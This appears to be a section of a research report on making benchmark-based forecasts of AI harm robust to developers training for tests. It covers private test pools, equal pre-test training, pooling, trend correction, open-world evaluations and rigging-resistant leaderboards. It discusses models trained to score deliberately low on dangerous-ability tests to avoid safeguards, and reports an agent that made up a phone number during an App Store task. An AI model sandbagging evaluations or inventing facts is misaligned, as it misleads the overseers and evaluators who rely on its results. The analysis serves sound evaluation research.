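Forecasters cannot yet show that the link between scores and harm is stable, but they can try to make it depend less on how developers train. In the score model, a score is the sum of capability ($C$), benchmark-specific gain ($G$) and noise ($e$). Most remedies are meant to reduce $G$ or $e$, or to make $G$ more equal. Other remedies adjust the forecast or measure something closer to harm.

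### Private and renewed tests

A private test removes the part of $G$ that comes from memorised answers, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, but the gain from practising similar tasks remains.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a way to discourage this narrower preparation too. In their game, an evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer does best by training for that list alone. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random after the developer finishes the model, the developer has to prepare for any task that might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer does not know which tasks the evaluator knows.

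The uncertainty shrinks as each round of testing reveals more tasks. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on society's loss that is proportional to $m/(m+N)$, where $m$ is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and $N$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, this fraction reaches 20% after ten rounds if each round reveals 10 tasks, and 50% if each reveals 40. Drawing 10 tasks instead of 40 lowers $G$, but it raises $e$ because it doubles the standard error of the score.

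Replacing a benchmark's old questions with new ones of the same kind does not stop developers from training for it, because they still learn which skills it favours. The evaluator also has to look for skills the benchmark leaves out, for example in reports of failures in use, and add tasks that cover them. In a simulation based on a multiple-choice benchmark, the loss kept growing without such corrections but peaked and then fell with them.

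After a test is renewed, a score of 70 may not mean what it did before, so forecasters would have to run the older AI models on the new test and refit the line. Keeping the questions secret also gives little protection against a negative $G$. A developer who wants a low score doesn't need to know the questions to train a model to do badly on anything that looks dangerous.

Renewal may also become more expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* treats a benchmark's validity as something that progress uses up. In its model, the contribution of question $j$ to validity is proportional to

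$$\phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, $c$ is the capability of the best models, and $z_j$ is how far developers have been able to prepare for the question, from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ is largest when difficulty matches capability. Keeping a question secret keeps $z_j$ low, but the question still loses its value once it is too easy for the best models.

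Evaluators then need harder questions, which only a few experts can write, and the paper assumes that the cost per question rises faster and faster with difficulty. Private test makers also invest too little, because they receive only part of the benefit. A company that captures a quarter of the benefit stops investing when another dollar would still bring society four dollars' worth of better measurement. The paper recommends pools of protected questions that experts keep renewing, with public funding and independent oversight. Evaluators would publish their procedures but not the questions. The urgency depends on how steeply costs really rise, and the paper's evidence on expert pay comes from a single labor platform.

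### The same training for every model

Evaluators can also give every AI model the same practice before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did when they compared older and newer models. $G$ then varies less between models, so it flattens the slope less. If this reduced the variance of $G$ from 0.5 to 0.05 in the score model, the slope would be 1.54 instead of 1.14.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried the method on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They trained each model on practice data for a benchmark before testing it, then compared how different benchmarks ranked the models. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88%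 of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

These results suggest that differences in preparation had hidden a common ability, but none of the 24 benchmarks measures how much a model helps an attacker. The method also needs practice data, and Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. Such a collection would itself be hazardous for a test of dangerous biology. The largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and outsiders would need a developer's cooperation to train a closed model.

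The choice of practice data matters too. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method in which the model learns from only one solved example, then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers. The training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Changing the solved example moved the results by less than a point.

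With this preparation, models that developers had trained for mathematics lost almost all of their 27-point average lead over the base model. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the lead came from familiarity with the task. But the preparation may also have taught the base model some real mathematics, in which case equal training removed a difference in capability as well as in $G$.

Whether the adjusted score is the better predictor of harm depends on what attackers can do. They can train an open-weight model themselves, so its score after extra training is relevant. Most users of a closed model use it as released, so the adjusted score could overstate how much the model helps them.

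### Pooling several benchmarks

Averaging several benchmarks reduces $e$. Suppose a forecaster averages four tests of the same capability, each with an independent error variance of 0.25. The error variance of the average is 0.25/4, or 0.0625, so the slope rises from 1.6 to 1.88, close to the true effect of 2. The table compares the resulting forecast errors with those from a single test.

| Change in the new AI models | Forecast from one test | Forecast from the average of four |
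|---|---|---|
| Mean capability rises by 2 | 0.8 too low | 0.24 too low |
| Training adds 1 point on that one test | 1.6 too high | 0.47 too high |
| Training adds 1 point on all four tests | 1.6 too high | 1.88 too high |

If developers train for all four tests at once, averaging the four scores makes the forecast worse. The average rises by the full gain from that training, and the steeper line turns the gain into a larger forecast error.

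Longer tests also help, but slowly. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that a leaderboard needs about four times as many tasks to halve the amount by which luck is expected to inflate its top score.

A few benchmarks may be enough to get most of the benefit of pooling. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about three quarters of the model-benchmark combinations missing. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on benchmarks they shared. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

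This regularity does not show that the factors measure capability. If some developers prepare more thoroughly for tests in general, their scores rise together and a factor partly reflects that preparation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its pooled capability estimates barely changed with the choice of anchor benchmark, but that check would not detect a gain common to all the benchmarks.

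Pooled results from several benchmarks are better for detecting a gain on just one of them. If a model scores 20 points higher on a benchmark than its other results predict, evaluators have a reason to look for leaked questions. They would miss small gains, because a change of testing software can shift a score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points.

The benchmarks in a pool should also differ from each other. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that choosing training data to match a few standard benchmarks raised those scores but reduced broader ability. Models whose data matched 39 diverse benchmarks remained broadly competitive. A developer who trains for a diverse pool may therefore have to add some real capability to score well.

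### Re-estimating the line and correcting the intercept

A forecaster can also keep updating the relation as it shifts. The simplest update is to add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. When mean capability rises by 2 in the score model, the old line is 0.8 too low at every score, so adding 0.8 would correct it.

However, the forecaster has to estimate the 0.8 shift from trials, and harm also varies for other reasons. Suppose the variance of harm around the line is again 2. Correcting the forecasts by the error observed for one model removes a squared error of 0.64 (0.8²) but adds 2 on average, so the forecasts get worse. Averaging the errors from four models reduces the added error to 0.5, and the correction helps slightly. If the shift is 1.6, one model is enough, because the correction removes 2.56 and adds only 2.

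Applying only part of the correction is safer. With one model and a shift of 0.8, the best share of the correction to apply is 0.64/(0.64 + 2), or about a quarter. But this calculation uses the true size of the shift, which the forecaster can only guess.

An intercept correction also assumes that the slope has not changed. When training for the benchmark lowered the slope to 1.14 in the earlier example, the old forecast was 2.06 too high for a model that scored 2. A forecaster who subtracts 2.06 from the forecast for a model that scores 3 still overestimates its harm by 0.46. Re-estimating the whole line on recent models would correct the slope too, but it requires more trials and discards the information in older trials.

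There is no direct evidence on how well re-estimation works for forecasting harm, but researchers have tested it on benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models. For each model, they used only five of its own scores and data from before its release. The median error was 4.83 points, so relations between benchmarks can carry over to new models reasonably well.

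*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It studies benchmarks like Cybench, on which the best models all get perfect scores. A language model compared transcripts, the records of how two AI models solved the same task, and judged which model showed more ability. The researchers calibrated these judgements on models from the previous half-year, then estimated how well newer models would do on harder tasks. The squared error of these estimates was 5.3 times smaller than assuming every new model was as capable as the average older one.

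That is an easy standard to meet when capability is rising, but the method failed to meet it in four of ten historical tests in mathematics and science. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. Recent data were least useful just after training had changed, when a forecaster would most need a new trend line.

### Longer tasks and fresh human trials

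Forecasters can rely less on the link between benchmark scores and harm by measuring something closer to harm. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* why ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do.

Scores can be too high because developers can optimise for any task precise enough to benchmark. Modern reinforcement learning uses tasks much like those in benchmarks, and even a hidden test may closely resemble the training tasks. Benchmarks also leave out much of the ambiguity of real work.

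Scores can be too low because evaluators run hundreds of tasks and can't spend much on each. An agent may fail because it encounters a CAPTCHA or a usage limit that a person could help it get past in real use. An average over many attempts is also a poor measure of what a model can do at its best. Effects like these make $G$ negative. If developers then fix an incidental problem, such as trouble clicking buttons on web pages, scores can jump even though the abilities an attacker needs have not changed.

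Kapoor and colleagues recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent a few long tasks in a real setting, help it past incidental obstacles, and study the record of what it did. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where to find some credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

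A success like this can refute a forecast that models cannot do something, but it does not show how often the agent would succeed. Differences between runs can be larger than differences between models. Repeating the task a year later would not give a clean comparison, because the agent could find more help online. Such results therefore cannot replace scores in a regression. For dangerous abilities, researchers would also need a harmless substitute for the real task, which brings back part of the gap between test and use.

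Human trials are better suited to a regression because they measure uplift directly. Each new trial replaces one model's forecast with a measurement and adds a data point to the regression. Evaluators should choose some models for trials at random, because selecting only models that score above a threshold would miss those whose scores were held down. If each model had a one-in-five chance of being selected at random, the chance that at least one of ten models with scores held down got a trial would be 89%.

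Including an older AI model in each new trial would also help. Otherwise, a forecaster cannot tell whether uplift changed because the models improved or because participants got better at using AI. But the trial would then need another group of participants.

### Benchmarks that allow for strategic developers

Evaluators can also try to make training for a benchmark less worthwhile. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a contest in which developers earn rewards for their rank and pay for any benchmark-specific training. If some developer can overtake the model ranked just above its own for less than the higher rank is worth, the contest has no stable outcome. If overtaking would cost every developer more than the higher rank is worth, the only stable outcome is that nobody trains for the test, and the ranking then reflects capability.

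Giving every model the same training before the test makes it harder for one to overtake another, because further practice brings smaller gains. Chen and colleagues studied five sizes of one model on a test of commonsense reasoning. They estimated that 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking under ordinary testing, but that it would take 384,668 after the evaluator had given every model 3,000 steps. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the 3,000 steps they observed, but even a much smaller number would discourage most developers.

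Whether a forecast holds also depends on how the leaderboard combines tasks. Suppose one AI model scores 80 on all ten tasks, while another scores 78 on nine tasks and 20 on the tenth. If the second model memorises the answers to the tenth task and scores 100 on it, its average rises from 72.2 to 80.2 and it takes the lead. If the leaderboard instead ranked the models by how many tasks each wins, the second model's developer would have to train it for six tasks to take the lead.

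Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat a benchmark as an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task is like bribing that voter. They calculated how many tasks each model's developer would have to train on to reach first place. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the median was 28% of the subjects when the leaderboard averaged scores and 78% when it used the mean win rate, which is the average share of models that a model matches or beats on each task. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the medians were 54% and 92%. The calculation favours the developer because it assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks.

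A win rate is a poor input for a harm forecast because it falls when stronger competitors arrive, even if the model and the harm it does stay the same. A forecaster would do better to use the underlying task scores and limit how much any one task can contribute.

Competition also affects which abilities developers build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes developers who divide their investment among several abilities to win as many comparisons with rivals as possible. Developers with similar strengths tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths can end up specialising. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive at one ability as at the other, and each invests only in its stronger one.

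Two models could have the same average score but differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker, if one were better at writing exploits and the other at writing essays. A forecaster can account for this specialisation by fitting a separate intercept for each developer, provided each developer's pattern of strengths stays the same. But that pattern may change. Using data from LM Arena, where people compare models' answers, Raman and colleagues found that developers improved most in categories where they were behind, though they kept some of their particular strengths.

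Evaluators can influence these choices through the weights they give to different questions. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a laboratory puts more effort into abilities that count for more in the score and are easier to improve, and the designer takes this into account when setting the weights. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates benchmarks that give reasoning and coding too much weight relative to users' needs, so providers who follow the scores invest in a different mix of abilities than users want. A forecaster who knows the weights could at least guess which abilities will improve faster.

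These models concern developers who want high scores. On a test of dangerous abilities, heavily weighted questions could encourage developers to build those abilities if high scores helped sell the AI system. If high scores triggered costly safeguards, developers would have a reason to do badly on those questions. Designers of such a test would need to model both motives, which would probably differ between companies.

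### Stating when a forecast applies

A forecast should name the class of training changes it covers, as a claim of super exogeneity should, and the safeguards it assumes. Readers could then see, for example, that the forecast does not cover a model whose developer has added a new training stage or started practising on similar tasks.

The range should be wider for models outside that class. In the score model, with a variance around the line of 2, the forecast for a score of 2 is 3.2, with a 90% range from about 0.9 to 5.5. The four changes in training considered earlier caused errors of between 0.8 and 2.06. If the forecaster expects shifts of that size in either direction, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the range becomes −0.2 to 6.6. (A negative number means less harm than the average older model did.)

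Setting this wider range requires judgement about how far the relation might move, because past forecast errors alone will not produce it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach a 90% range to each predicted score, calibrated on the errors their method made on known scores. That is a sound way to set the range for similar models, but it cannot account for a kind of training absent from the data.

If the forecaster knows the likely direction of the error, they should shift the range as well as widen it. For example, if the developer has probably held its scores down by about 1 point to avoid safeguards, the central forecast for a score of 2 becomes 4.8, and the range runs from about 2.5 to 7.1 before any widening. Forecasters can make such adjustments only if developers disclose how they trained the model and prepared it for the test. If a developer doesn't disclose enough to show that its model belongs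 to the stated class, the forecaster should use the wider range.
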